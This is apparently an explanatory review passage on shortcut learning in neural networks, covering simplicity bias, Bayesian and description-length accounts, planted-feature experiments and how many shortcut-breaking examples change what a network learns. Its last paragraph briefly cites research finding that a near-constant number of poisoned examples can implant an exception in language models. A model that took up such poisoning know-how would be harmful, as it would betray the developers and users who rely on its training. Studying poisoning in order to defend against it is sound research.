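After ordinary fine-tuning with a small learning rate, the networks still followed the box almost every time an image had one. The clean images are not shortcut-breaking examples, because the shortcut gives no answer without a box. The weights that respond to the box have almost no effect on the loss for these images, so fine-tuning does little to change them. This also helps explain why retraining the last layer worked less well here than in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, where the retraining examples still had backgrounds and relying on those backgrounds caused errors.

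Lubana and colleagues then measured the loss at parameter settings between those of a network that relied on the box and those of another trained without boxes. The loss rose and then fell along a straight line between the two, even after they reordered the hidden units to match as closely as possible, but it stayed low along a suitable curve. They argue that, with enough parameters, some low-loss path always exists between two such solutions.

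This makes a barrier a less likely explanation for shortcuts in large networks. The h in Wang and Zhu's formula is the height of the lowest pass over all routes, so a bump on the straight line doesn't raise h if a curved route avoids it. SGD may not find the curved route, though. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that when noisy training moves along a connected set of minima, the noise pulls the parameters towards more degenerate regions, which generally have lower LLCs. In an exact tie, a network could therefore drift from the intended solution back to a simpler shortcut without crossing a barrier.

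After fine-tuning with small or medium learning rates, the networks still used the box, and a straight low-loss line still connected them to their starting point. A large learning rate broke this connection and stopped the networks relying on the box, though Lubana and colleagues warn that it is also likely to distort useful features. If the box had matched the label in every original image, even a small learning rate changed the networks' behaviour, because they had learned nothing about the objects themselves and had to learn new features to classify the clean images.

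Lubana and colleagues used these findings to design connectivity-based fine-tuning, which adds two penalties. One pushes the new parameters away from the old ones until the loss has a bump on the straight line between them. The other makes the network's internal activity similar for images with and without the box. The method almost eliminated the shortcut on the ten-class photographs but worked less well on a similar dataset with 100 classes. When 90 percent of the original images had a box, accuracy on the 100-class dataset was still 72.9 percent with the box and 28.5 percent without it.

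### Larger steps, less reliance on shortcuts

The learning rate also matters when training from scratch. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) varied the learning rate on several image tasks in which 2.5 or 10 percent of training examples broke the shortcut. Most runs continued until the network classified every training example correctly. Across several architectures, larger learning rates led to higher accuracy on test images where the shortcut was useless, up to the point where training became unstable. An image transformer pretrained on ImageNet showed the same pattern on the hair colour and bird tasks.

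Barsbey and colleagues attribute this to confident mistakes. The network learns the shortcut first at any learning rate, but large steps make its outputs grow quickly. Suppose 2.5 percent of examples break the shortcut, which gives them a margin of −m and ordinary examples a margin of m. The exceptions account for about 10 percent of the total loss when m is 1, and about 95 percent when m is 5, because the loss on ordinary examples is then almost zero. The next updates mostly correct the shortcut's errors. With small steps this effect is weaker, and the network can keep the shortcut while it memorises the exceptions.

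Test accuracy tended to be highest in the runs where shortcut-breaking examples reached the largest share of the loss, which supports the account given by Barsbey and colleagues. But the same correlation would appear if the learning rate affected the loss share and the accuracy for separate reasons, and they say their account is far from a complete explanation.

The result is still relevant to whether networks keep shortcuts because they have too little data. Every run on a given task used the same examples, so a network that relied heavily on the shortcut at a small learning rate could have relied on it less without more data.

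The result also seems to contradict the idealised picture in which 1/T acts as n. A larger learning rate means more noise and a smaller effective n, which should favour the simpler solution, supposedly the shortcut. One possible explanation is that these networks never settle into the long-run distribution. Another is that the shortcut is no longer the simpler solution once the network has fitted every training example, because the network must then also memorise the exceptions. The shortcut and the memorised exceptions together could easily be more complex than the intended rule. Barsbey and colleagues found that networks trained with larger learning rates kept more of their accuracy when units were removed, which fits the second explanation, but pruning does not measure the LLC.

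## Controlled experiments on which feature is learned first

In ordinary photographs, nobody knows how simple each feature is or how well it predicts the label. To test whether networks prefer simple features, researchers therefore build datasets with planted features and check which one a network uses. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier tests relied on partly artificial data because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition.

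### One simple feature against many complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the labels using that feature alone. In their main dataset, each example consists of 50 numbers, each of which is a feature. The simple feature is negative for one label and positive for the other, so one cut separates them. For each of the other 49 features, the two labels alternate across five bands, which takes four cuts. Each of the 50 features predicts the label perfectly on its own.

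After training a network, Shah and colleagues shuffled some of the features among the examples and measured how well the network still ranked examples with one label above examples with the other, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the score to 0.5. Shuffling all the complex features left it at 1.0 and barely changed the network's outputs. The result was the same with 249 complex features. Given one five-band feature and many seven-band features, networks used the five-band one, so their preference depended on how simple a feature was relative to the others.

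Networks could learn the complex features when the simple feature was removed, reaching 100 percent accuracy on the same number of examples. In the images that joined digits to vehicles, a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4 percent accuracy.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less reliable. In a tenth of the examples it took a random value near zero, which limited its accuracy to 95 percent, while the seven-band features remained perfect. The networks still used only the simple feature. They classified 98 to 99.9 percent of the training examples correctly but only 94 to 95 percent of new ones, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not help. The loss gap of about 0.07 per example is large enough for the free energy formula to predict an eventual switch, but Shah and colleagues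 did not vary the amount of data.

They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and a three-band feature. One label occupies the middle band and the other occupies both sides, so the feature's average value is the same for both labels. The first gradient steps therefore get little signal from this feature, and its weights hardly change while those on the simple feature grow quickly. The theorem covers only a fixed number of steps, so it explains which feature the network learns first but not whether it would ever learn the other.

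A boundary based on all 50 features would lie much further from the training examples than the one the networks learned, so the preference for wide margins that Nagarajan and colleagues found in linear classifiers can't explain this result.

### Equally reliable cues in images

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that how easily a property could be read from an untrained network predicted which property the network would prefer after training. They drew objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and tested how accurately a linear classifier could identify each property from the untrained network's internal activity. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these properties always matched the label. These networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and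 shape more strongly than texture.

This measure comes from the untrained network, so it avoids the circularity of calling a feature simple because the network learned it quickly. The property the network relied on less predicted the label perfectly, yet training sometimes made it harder to read from the network than it was at the start.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared networks' preferences among cues with an estimate of each cue's complexity. Their images showed simple figures that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. Each of these cues had three values, and all of them matched the label in every training image. To estimate a cue's complexity, they trained networks of different sizes to label images by that cue alone, then counted the parameters in the smallest network that got at least 99 percent of its training images right.

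| Cue | Parameters needed | Rank in network's preference | Rank in size of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The preference ranking comes from a convolutional network. A fully connected network and a transformer used colour almost exclusively. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour as a cue, networks relied on size instead. The ranking hardly varied over ten random initialisations, whereas in the bracket task the seed could change which rule a network learned. In photographs of faces, networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. None of the three cues fully explained the networks' accuracy, so the networks were probably also using something the researchers hadn't labelled.

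The last column of the table comes from an attempt to measure how much of parameter space leads to each cue. Scimeca and colleagues took a network that relied on one cue, moved its parameters a certain distance in a random direction, and retrained it on the images in which all cues matched. Networks that relied on colour returned to it even from far away, whereas networks that relied on other cues switched to colour more often as the distance grew. They also found curved paths of almost zero loss between networks that used different cues. Most of the networks along the path from colour to orientation used colour.

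These results fit the Bayesian account, in which simpler solutions occupy more of parameter space, but they don't test its formula. The basin measurement involves retraining, so it partly reflects where gradient descent tends to go. A single distance also cannot show how quickly the volume of good parameter settings shrinks, which the local learning coefficient (LLC) measures. In this experiment, the basin measurements ranked the shape and size features in the opposite order from the parameter counts.

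Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference with a result from algorithmic information theory, by which the probability of getting a function f from random parameters is at most about 2^(−aK + b), where K is the length of the shortest program for f, and a and b are constants. Because this is only an upper limit, it implies that functions whose shortest program is long are rare, but some functions with short programs may be rare too.

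### Reliability against ease of use

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether networks would rely on an easier feature when a harder one predicted the label better. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could compute the feature in the first half, while the feature in the second half required XOR. The hard feature matched the label 90 percent of the time. Networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80 percent of the time.

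The training set had only 256 examples, so a Bayesian learner might have done the same. The best rule based on the easy feature has an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.33 for the best rule based on the hard feature. With 256 examples, the free energy formula still favours the easy rule if the complexity gap is more than about 8. A gap that large seems possible, but nobody measured it. The hard feature was mostly unreadable from the network's activity unless the network was using it. By contrast, in the image experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues, networks had often learned the intended feature but gave it too little weight.

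Hermann and colleagues varied a feature's availability (how easy it is to extract) separately from its predictivity (how reliably it predicts the label). They embedded two numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the intended feature, each in a random direction of a 100-dimensional input. The intended feature was 90 percent predictive. They made a feature more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. They then compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically optimal classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1.

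When the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the intended feature but only 85 percent predictive, networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did, and this bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear networks showed little bias. Hermann and colleagues derived the same contrast mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer, using several approximations. They found that when two features are equally predictive, a network with the common ReLU activation function favours the more available one, while a linear network favours neither.

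This seems to conflict with the finding of Puli and colleagues, whose linear classifier relied heavily on an enlarged shortcut. However, their data included hundreds of noise inputs that the classifier could use to memorise the exceptions to the shortcut, whereas the inputs in the experiment by Hermann and colleagues contain only the two features.

Like the two-number task of Nagarajan and colleagues, these experiments produced a preference for the shortcut without any difference in complexity, since multiplying a feature by 64 doesn't change how complex the rule is. Every training set had 3,200 examples, so the experiments don't show whether the preference would fade with more data, as the Bayesian account predicts.

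*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives a formula for this trade-off at the start of training in its simplified model. The network learns the shortcut faster if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature, and α is the share of examples on which the shortcut is right. If the shortcut is right 95 percent of the time, it needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the intended feature. If it is right 75 percent of the time, it needs to be twice as strong.

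Availability also matters in the bird photographs. Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99 percent predictive and varied how often the background matched it. As the background became more predictive, networks relied on it far more than an optimal classifier would. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat. A developer who knows the shortcut could therefore reduce a network's reliance on it without collecting new examples.

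### Learning both features at once

Most of these experiments examined networks only after training, but Qiu and colleagues tracked how closely a network's answers matched each planted feature as it trained on a steady stream of new examples. In one task, the shortcut was a parity over four inputs and the intended feature was a parity over ten, and the two agreed 90 percent of the time. The network's answers at first matched the shortcut almost completely, and it learned the intended feature much later. Networks trained on bird photographs and coloured digits went through a similar sequence.

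The staircase tasks did not. A staircase function of inputs that are each +1 or −1 depends on whether the sum

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …

is negative. The first term is a single input, which is easy to learn, and each term the network learns makes the next one easier. Qiu and colleagues used a shortcut with 7 terms and an intended feature with 14, which again agreed 90 percent of the time. Although the intended feature was more complex overall, the network learned parts of both at the same time.

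This is probably because the first steps of both staircases are equally easy. A parity has no easy first step, because knowing only some of its inputs doesn't help predict the answer. The same is true of XOR, the intended rule in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof that a network learns the shortcut first, so their result may not apply to intended features that a network can learn gradually. Many real features can probably be learned gradually, and Qiu and colleagues note that loss curves on real datasets look more like those for staircases than those for parities.

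This matters for methods that try to find shortcut-breaking examples automatically. One popular approach is to stop training early, assume that the network has learned only the shortcut, and give extra weight to the examples it gets wrong. Qiu and colleagues measured how well such methods found these examples by dividing the number that were both flagged and truly shortcut-breaking by the number that were either. The score never reached 0.5 on a difficult staircase task or on images that joined a cat or dog to a car or truck. After retraining with the extra weight, accuracy on the worst group was 42 percent for the staircase task and 53 percent for the images, while random guessing would give 50 percent.

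The shortcut can slow learning of the intended feature even when the network doesn't learn the shortcut first. For parities, Qiu and colleagues derived a formula for the loss of signal that the gradient account describes. Once the network has learned the shortcut as strongly as the data justify, the gradient for the intended feature falls to 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the correlation, where λ is the share of examples on which the shortcut is right. In the experiments, training time rose sharply once λ passed about 0.8. The formula doesn't cover staircases, because there the network has already learned some of the intended feature by the time it has learned the shortcut.

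Whether the shortcut persists also depends on the correlation. At λ = 0.6, the hidden units that computed it weakened once the network had learned the intended feature, but at λ = 0.9 they remained.

The staircase results are evidence against the idea that every network goes through one shortcut phase and then one phase with the intended solution. The Bayesian account can accommodate them only by adding intermediate phases in which the network computes parts of both features. It would then predict several critical sample sizes instead of one, and some of a network's correct answers halfway through training could come from the intended feature.

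### Do image networks prefer texture?

A 2019 paper led by Robert Geirhos reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classify objects mainly by texture, whereas people classify them by shape. The evidence came from 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. The claim became a standard example of a shortcut, but researchers have since questioned the test.

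Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that the hybrid images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the supposed textures included colours and pieces of outline. The people in the original study also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs instead of making two compete. They smoothed away fine texture, or cut each image into a grid of tiles and shuffled them. A coarse grid disrupts the overall outline, while a fine grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel.

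The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and two versions of the same network kept.

| | Texture smoothed | Coarse grid shuffled | Fine grid shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent preference for texture. However, they did not weaken the two cues equally. By their own measures, smoothing of this kind left about half of the texture in an image, while shuffling the fine grid left less than a fifth of the shape. This imbalance could explain some of the difference between 80 and 28 percent. They acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture behind and that shuffling adds artificial edges.

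Other work supports their criticism of the hybrid images. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background substantially raised the shape scores of 86 networks. One would expect this if the area a cue covers affects its availability.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that convolutional networks often recognised neither cue in the hybrid images. When the networks could choose any ImageNet label, they named the shape 4 percent of the time and the texture 21 percent. The original score is the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers, so a network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent. On clearer images that each contained only one cue, the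 networks recognised 46 percent of shapes and 63 percent of textures. These figures show that the networks can use both cues, but not which cue they would prefer when the two conflict, especially since the shapes and textures came from different categories.

Even a reliable measurement of texture preference would not show that networks prefer simple features. ImageNet was not designed to make texture and shape equally predictive, so a network might use texture because it predicts the label better. When Hermann and Lampinen made images in which the two were equally predictive, networks preferred shape. Burgert and colleagues found that the same architecture relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images. This suggests the preference depends heavily on the data.

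### Where measures of simplicity disagree

These experiments measured simplicity in different ways, and there are other definitions. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) lists some based on the size and position of a feature in an image, on parity functions, and on how few directions of the input a network needs. The measures often agree on which feature is simpler. For instance, Shah and colleagues' simple feature needs fewer cuts than the others, has a shorter description and produces a stronger gradient at the start of training. When all the measures agree, an experiment cannot show which of them matters.

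The measures differ on parity functions. For an input of 1,000 numbers, each +1 or −1, the table compares a parity over ten of the numbers with a parity over four. It also shows what happens to each measure if an experimenter makes a feature's inputs ten times as large.

| Measure | Parity over ten inputs, compared with four | Effect of making the inputs ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Straight cuts needed | 10 against 4 | None |
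| Description length | About 78 bits against 35 to say which inputs count | Almost none |
| Examples needed in principle | About 80 against 35 | None |
| Gradient at the start of training | Millions of times weaker | Stronger |
| LLC | Not measured | None |

The third row assumes a learner that can check every possible parity, so each example rules out about half of those that remain. The fourth row uses the scaling from Qiu and colleagues' analysis of a network with one hidden layer. A parity over ten inputs therefore has a fairly short description and needs few examples, but gradient descent would have great difficulty finding it.

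The LLC also does not always match description length. In linear regression with d inputs, the LLC is d/2 whether the true rule uses one input or all of them, because the weight on an ignored input must also take a particular value, zero. But the one-input rule is much shorter to state. None of the planted-feature experiments measured the LLC, so they give only indirect support to the claim that networks tend to learn shortcuts with a lower LLC.

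A rule's complexity can also depend on the network, as in the bracket task. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to speech, where the ease of saying a word depends on the speaker's vocal organs and experience as well as the word's length.

A more decisive experiment would plant two features that the measures rank in opposite orders. One could be the parity of ten inputs, and the other a majority vote over all 1,000 inputs, with each input randomly assigned to count for or against. The vote needs only one linear cut and gives a much stronger gradient at the start of training, but stating it exactly takes about 1,000 bits. If both features always matched the label, the gradient account would predict that a network learns the vote, whereas a bias towards short descriptions would lead it to learn the parity. Researchers would have to calculate the description lengths directly. With an estimate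 based on the smallest network that training can fit, like that of Scimeca and colleagues, the parity would appear complex simply because gradient descent struggles to learn it.

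## How many shortcut-breaking examples are needed

Most experiments with planted features keep the size of the training set fixed, so they show which feature a network relies on but not how much data would make it rely on another. The free energy formula predicts the critical sample size, but that total includes ordinary examples, which are usually plentiful. The critical count is more useful to someone collecting data because it includes only the shortcut-breaking examples present when the intended solution overtakes the shortcut.

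### Turning the gaps into a count

Suppose the intended solution has zero loss and a fraction ε of the examples break the shortcut. The loss gap is then the average cross-entropy of the best shortcut-only rule, which is the binary entropy H(ε) given by the formula in the first section. With natural logarithms, H(ε) is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The critical sample size is the n at which n / ln n equals the complexity gap divided by H(ε), and the critical count of shortcut-breaking examples is εn.

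The table shows this calculation for a complexity gap of 50, a figure invented for illustration. The last column shows the results for a dataset in which a random 5 percent of the labels are wrong.

| Share of examples that break the shortcut | Loss gap, in nats | Critical sample size | Critical count | Critical count with 5% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 1,070 | 107 | 182 |
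| 1% | 0.056 | 8,000 | 80 | 192 |
| 0.1% | 0.0079 | 71,000 | 71 | 234 |
| 0.01% | 0.0010 | 656,000 | 66 | 280 |

When shortcut-breaking examples make up 0.1 percent of the data instead of 1 percent, the dataset has to be about nine times larger, but the critical number of these examples only falls from 80 to 71.

This happens because each exception adds more to the shortcut's loss when exceptions are rare. A predictor that gives the shortcut's answer 99 percent probability loses 4.6 nats when the shortcut fails, and one that gives it 99.9 percent loses 6.9. The predictor also loses a little on every ordinary example because it is less than certain, which adds about 1 nat per exception and brings the totals to 5.6 and 7.9 nats. The complexity penalty on the intended solution, 50 ln n, rises from about 450 nats in the first case to about 560 in the second. Dividing the penalty by the total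 loss per exception gives 80 and 71 exceptions. If exceptions became rarer still, the count would slowly approach 50, which is the complexity gap.

Wrong labels remove this compensation. Both rules now have to allow for errors, so each exception counts at most about 2.6 nats more against the shortcut than against the intended solution, however rare exceptions are. The complexity penalty still grows with ln n, so the critical count rises as exceptions get rarer.

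The number of shortcut-breaking examples needed is also roughly proportional to the complexity gap. When 1 percent of examples break the shortcut, the formula gives about 6 for a gap of 5 and about 1,030 for a gap of 500. Unless the gap has been measured, the formula can predict how the number changes with the mix of data, but not how large it is.

If the formula is right, deliberately collecting shortcut-breaking examples requires far fewer new examples than collecting more of the same. Someone with 5,000 ordinary examples and a complexity gap of 50 would need to add about 84 shortcut-breaking ones to make the network switch away from the shortcut. If they collected at random and only one new example in a thousand broke the shortcut, they would need tens of thousands.

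### The same calculation in bits

The compression account gives a similar result. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and then encode the training labels using its predictions. A label to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is the cross-entropy loss measured in bits. The shortcut loses its advantage once the extra bits it needs to encode the labels exceed the extra bits needed to describe the intended model.

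Suppose the intended model takes 650 more bits to describe than the shortcut. At an ε of 1 percent, the shortcut uses 0.081 extra bits per example, so the switch again comes at about 8,000 examples, 80 of which break the shortcut. At 0.1 percent, it comes at 57,000 examples, 57 of which break the shortcut. This number falls faster than in the Bayesian version because the difference in description length between the models is fixed instead of growing with ln n. Keeping it fixed is a simplification, since larger datasets make it worthwhile to state a model's parameters more precisely, which takes more bits.

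Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) give a general version of the principle in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. A rule that saves Δ bits on a share π of inputs lowers the average loss by only πΔ. If the inputs where the rule helps become ten times rarer, it takes ten times as much data for the rule to save as many bits as it takes to describe, but about the same number of relevant examples.

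### A test on coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested whether description lengths predict when real networks change features. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. In the shortcut version of the task, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, and its colour did so 75 percent of the time in the main experiment.

Calculating the shortest possible description of a neural network is impossible in practice, so they estimated its length by prequential coding. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, encoding each block with the current network's predictions, and after each block both sides train on everything sent so far. The receiver ends up with the trained network even though the sender never transmits its parameters. The early labels take more bits to encode than they would with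 the final network, and the total excess is the estimated description length of the final network.

To get a separate estimate for each feature, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the other features so that only one was useful. They trained a small network with two hidden layers from scratch at several dataset sizes. They also included partly learned versions of each rule as candidates, such as a network that had learned only the rough outlines of the digits. For each dataset size, they calculated which candidate gave the shortest total message, and they recorded the size at which this changed from a colour rule to a shape rule.

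They compared these predictions with the behaviour of ordinary networks trained on images in which both features were available. To test reliance on a feature, they shuffled it among the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. The observed switch was the dataset size at which shuffling the shape began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the colour. Across all configurations, including those of a second task with a more complex unreliable cue, the predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976. The predicted values were also close to the observed ones, which a high correlation alone doesn't guarantee, since every prediction could be off by the same factor.

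As predicted, networks abandoned colour sooner when the colour cue was noisier. But they changed gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. Marty and colleagues attribute this to their candidate rules, which each use only one feature. Near the switch, a mixed rule that uses both shape and colour may give a shorter message than either single-feature rule. A developer who tested a network in this range would find that it still relied partly on the shortcut, but that wouldn't show that the data had no effect.

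The test is strong evidence that the trade-off can predict feature use, but weaker evidence that low complexity is the cause. In prequential coding, a simple feature is one that the network learns from few examples. If a network learns colour quickly because colour covers many pixels, colour will therefore count as simple. Donoway and colleagues point out that such code lengths depend on the training algorithm as well as the data. So the experiment used how quickly networks learn each feature alone to predict which they use when both are present. This prediction could have failed, because competition between the features could have delayed the switch, as the gradient account would suggest. But to show that low complexity is the cause, the experiment would also need a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on learning speed.

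The experiment also did not test whether the number of shortcut-breaking examples needed is nearly constant. Marty and colleagues compared total dataset sizes, and making the colour cue noisier changed both the number and the share of these examples.

### When more data leads away from the intended solution

More data favours whichever rule best predicts the training labels, and that isn't always the intended rule. Marty and colleagues built a second version of their task to show this. They reversed 15 percent of the labels, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 85 percent of the time. The images came from two equally common sources that used opposite colour codes, so colour alone didn't help predict the label. But each image also had a pattern of dark and light pixels along one edge, drawn from a set of 50 belonging to its source. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify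 the source, interpret the colour correctly and predict every label, including the reversed ones.

Networks relied mainly on shape when they had moderate amounts of data, but with more data they moved to the patterns and relied less on shape. Using more patterns made the unreliable rule more complex and delayed this change, as the theory predicts. No other part of the study directly varied a feature's complexity, so its evidence about complexity concerns only the move away from the intended solution.

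The intended solution therefore has a window of dataset sizes. The window opens at

(extra bits of the intended model over the shortcut) / (bits it saves per example)

and closes at

(extra bits of the complex rule over the intended model) / (bits it saves per example).

In the earlier illustration, the window opens at about 8,000 examples. If a complex rule took a further 20,000 bits to describe and saved another 0.1 bits per example, the window would close at 200,000 examples. If the closing size is smaller than the opening size, there is no window, and a learner that minimises description length goes directly from the shortcut to the complex rule.

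Shortcut-breaking examples lower the opening size. The closing size depends instead on whether some other cue predicts the labels better than the intended rule does. If the intended rule has zero loss, as in the illustration at the start, no other rule can be more accurate and the window never closes. Intended rules with zero loss are probably uncommon in natural data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves for a regression model that relying on a spurious feature can lower the loss on test data from the same source as the training data.

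Marty and colleagues observe that limiting the data can keep a network from learning the complex rule, as it did in their experiment. Doing this deliberately is risky, because a developer who doesn't know the right range might use too little data. Correcting the labels or varying the edge patterns would address the cause.

The transformers that moved from ridge regression to memorised rules went through a similar sequence. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, also found it in other tasks, such as estimating the contents of an urn from a series of draws. A formula with three fitted constants, which weighs each strategy's loss against its complexity, predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training, even in conditions not used for the fit. As with the edge patterns, the strategy that generalises lasted longer when there was more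 to memorise. Doubling the number of urns or rules in the training data more than doubled the time before a transformer abandoned that strategy.

### A shortcut with memorised exceptions

The calculations so far assume that a network using the shortcut keeps getting the exceptions wrong. Large networks usually memorise them instead.

Memorising the exceptions saves almost no description length. Listing which 80 of 8,000 examples are exceptions takes about 445 nats, and a predictor that accepts those errors loses about 448. A Bayesian learner faces the same limit on average if the exceptions are unpredictable, because its prior has to be spread over every possible set of exceptions. So under both accounts, the critical count should stay close to 80 whether or not the network memorises.

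Gradient descent, however, favours small weights, so its bias against memorising an example depends on how much extra weight that requires, not how many bits. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, analysed a linear classifier with one input for the intended feature, one for the shortcut and many for noise. As in the experiment by Puli and colleagues, the classifier can use the noise to memorise examples.

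In this model, the shortcut measures the background very reliably, while the intended feature is a noisy measurement of the label. A classifier based on the shortcut has to memorise only the k shortcut-breaking examples. A classifier based on the intended feature has to memorise every example where the measurement is too far off, and these make up a constant share of the dataset. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the squared size of the weights is at most a + bk for the best shortcut classifier and at least cn for any classifier that uses the intended feature without the shortcut, where n is the number of examples in the dataset and a, b and c are constants.

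The shortcut therefore keeps its advantage until k reaches some fixed share of n. Suppose the intended feature requires memorising 2 percent of all examples, each as hard to memorise as an exception to the shortcut. The shortcut-breaking examples would then have to exceed roughly 2 percent of the data, or 160 in a dataset of 8,000 and 1,420 in one of 71,000. Below that share, collecting more data with the same mix would never remove the shortcut's advantage. If the intended feature were perfectly reliable, a fixed number of shortcut-breaking examples should again be enough, but that number would be higher in networks that can memorise more easily.

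The theorem covers an extreme case, in which at most one example in 2,001 breaks the shortcut. With enough noise inputs, the classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the examples in its worst group. Without noise inputs, and with each group given equal weight in training, it misclassifies less than a quarter of its worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that judged hair colour from celebrity photographs, again giving each group equal weight. The narrowest network could not fit all the training images, and its error on the worst test group was 25.6 percent. As they widened the network, its training error fell to zero, but its error on the worst group rose above 60 percent. When they replaced the shortcut with noise in a synthetic version of the task, larger models no longer did worse. This supports the explanation that large models were using the shortcut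 and memorising the examples it did not fit.

Discarding data then improved the large models. Randomly removing images until all four groups were as small as the smallest left 3.4 percent of the celebrity photographs. A wide network trained on this subset had an error of 15.1 percent on the worst group, lower than that of any network trained on all the photographs with equal group weights. On the bird task, the same method kept 4.6 percent of the images, and large models again did about as well as or better than the best model trained on all of them.

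The bird result is hard to reconcile with a fixed critical count. The full dataset has about 240 shortcut-breaking images and the balanced subset only about 110, yet large models relied on the background less after training on the subset. The free energy formula predicts the reverse. If recognising the bird gives zero loss, the full dataset can displace a background-only rule when the complexity gap is below about 112, but the subset can do so only when the gap is below about 29. In the formula, deleting ordinary examples removes evidence against the shortcut, because a model that uses the shortcut cautiously incurs a small loss on each of them. Sagawa and colleagues argue that deletion works because it reduces the number of examples that a model using the intended rule would have to memorise.

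The comparison suggests that for models large enough to memorise, the share of shortcut-breaking examples can matter more than their number. But the bird models were linear classifiers on top of a fixed pretrained network, a case the free energy formula doesn't properly cover, and the complexity gap could change when the data change.

The number needed can also depend on training settings, so a count measured with one set may be wrong for another. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that smaller batches, which make the training steps noisier, reduced reliance on colour in experiments on coloured digits. Barsbey and colleagues found that larger learning rates had a similar effect.

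### Counts and shares in language models

Language models start fine-tuning with a great deal of relevant knowledge, which should reduce the number of shortcut-breaking examples they need. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining supplies part of the description of a complex rule, so the model needs less data to learn it. Donoway and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model already contains the right rule among a few candidates, and a single example that fits only that rule can be enough to select it.

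The same readiness can also let a model learn a shortcut from few examples. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, an open language model whose fine-tuning data are public. About 250 of its roughly 940,000 fine-tuning prompts are questions about when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the training answers deny the claim. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Always denying the claim fit the training examples for this question format as well as checking the facts did.

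Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different numbers of these denials and of shortcut-breaking examples, which here are correct answers about real inventors. Removing denials and adding correct answers each made the model deny fewer true claims, and the retrained models still rejected more than 90 percent of the false ones. The 250 prompts belong to a set of about 11,000 that teach the model to challenge users, and leaving out that whole set also made the model deny true claims less often. The number of correct answers needed therefore depends partly on examples that don't involve inventors.

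Another of Tülu 3's habits changed gradually, with no obvious switch point. In the training data, 93 percent of mathematics problems laid out in two parts had answers ending with "I hope it is correct", and the model picked up the phrase. When Murray and colleagues mixed in similar problems whose answers lacked it, the model used the phrase less often, in a way that suggested it was learning the phrase's frequency. Minimising the loss should produce this behaviour when nothing in the question determines whether the phrase will appear. A critical number of exceptions makes sense only if some better rule explains them.

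Larger experiments support both a fixed count and a fixed share of the training data, under different conditions. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of rare examples needed to teach language models of up to 13 billion parameters an exception to their usual behaviour stayed nearly constant as the rest of the training data grew.

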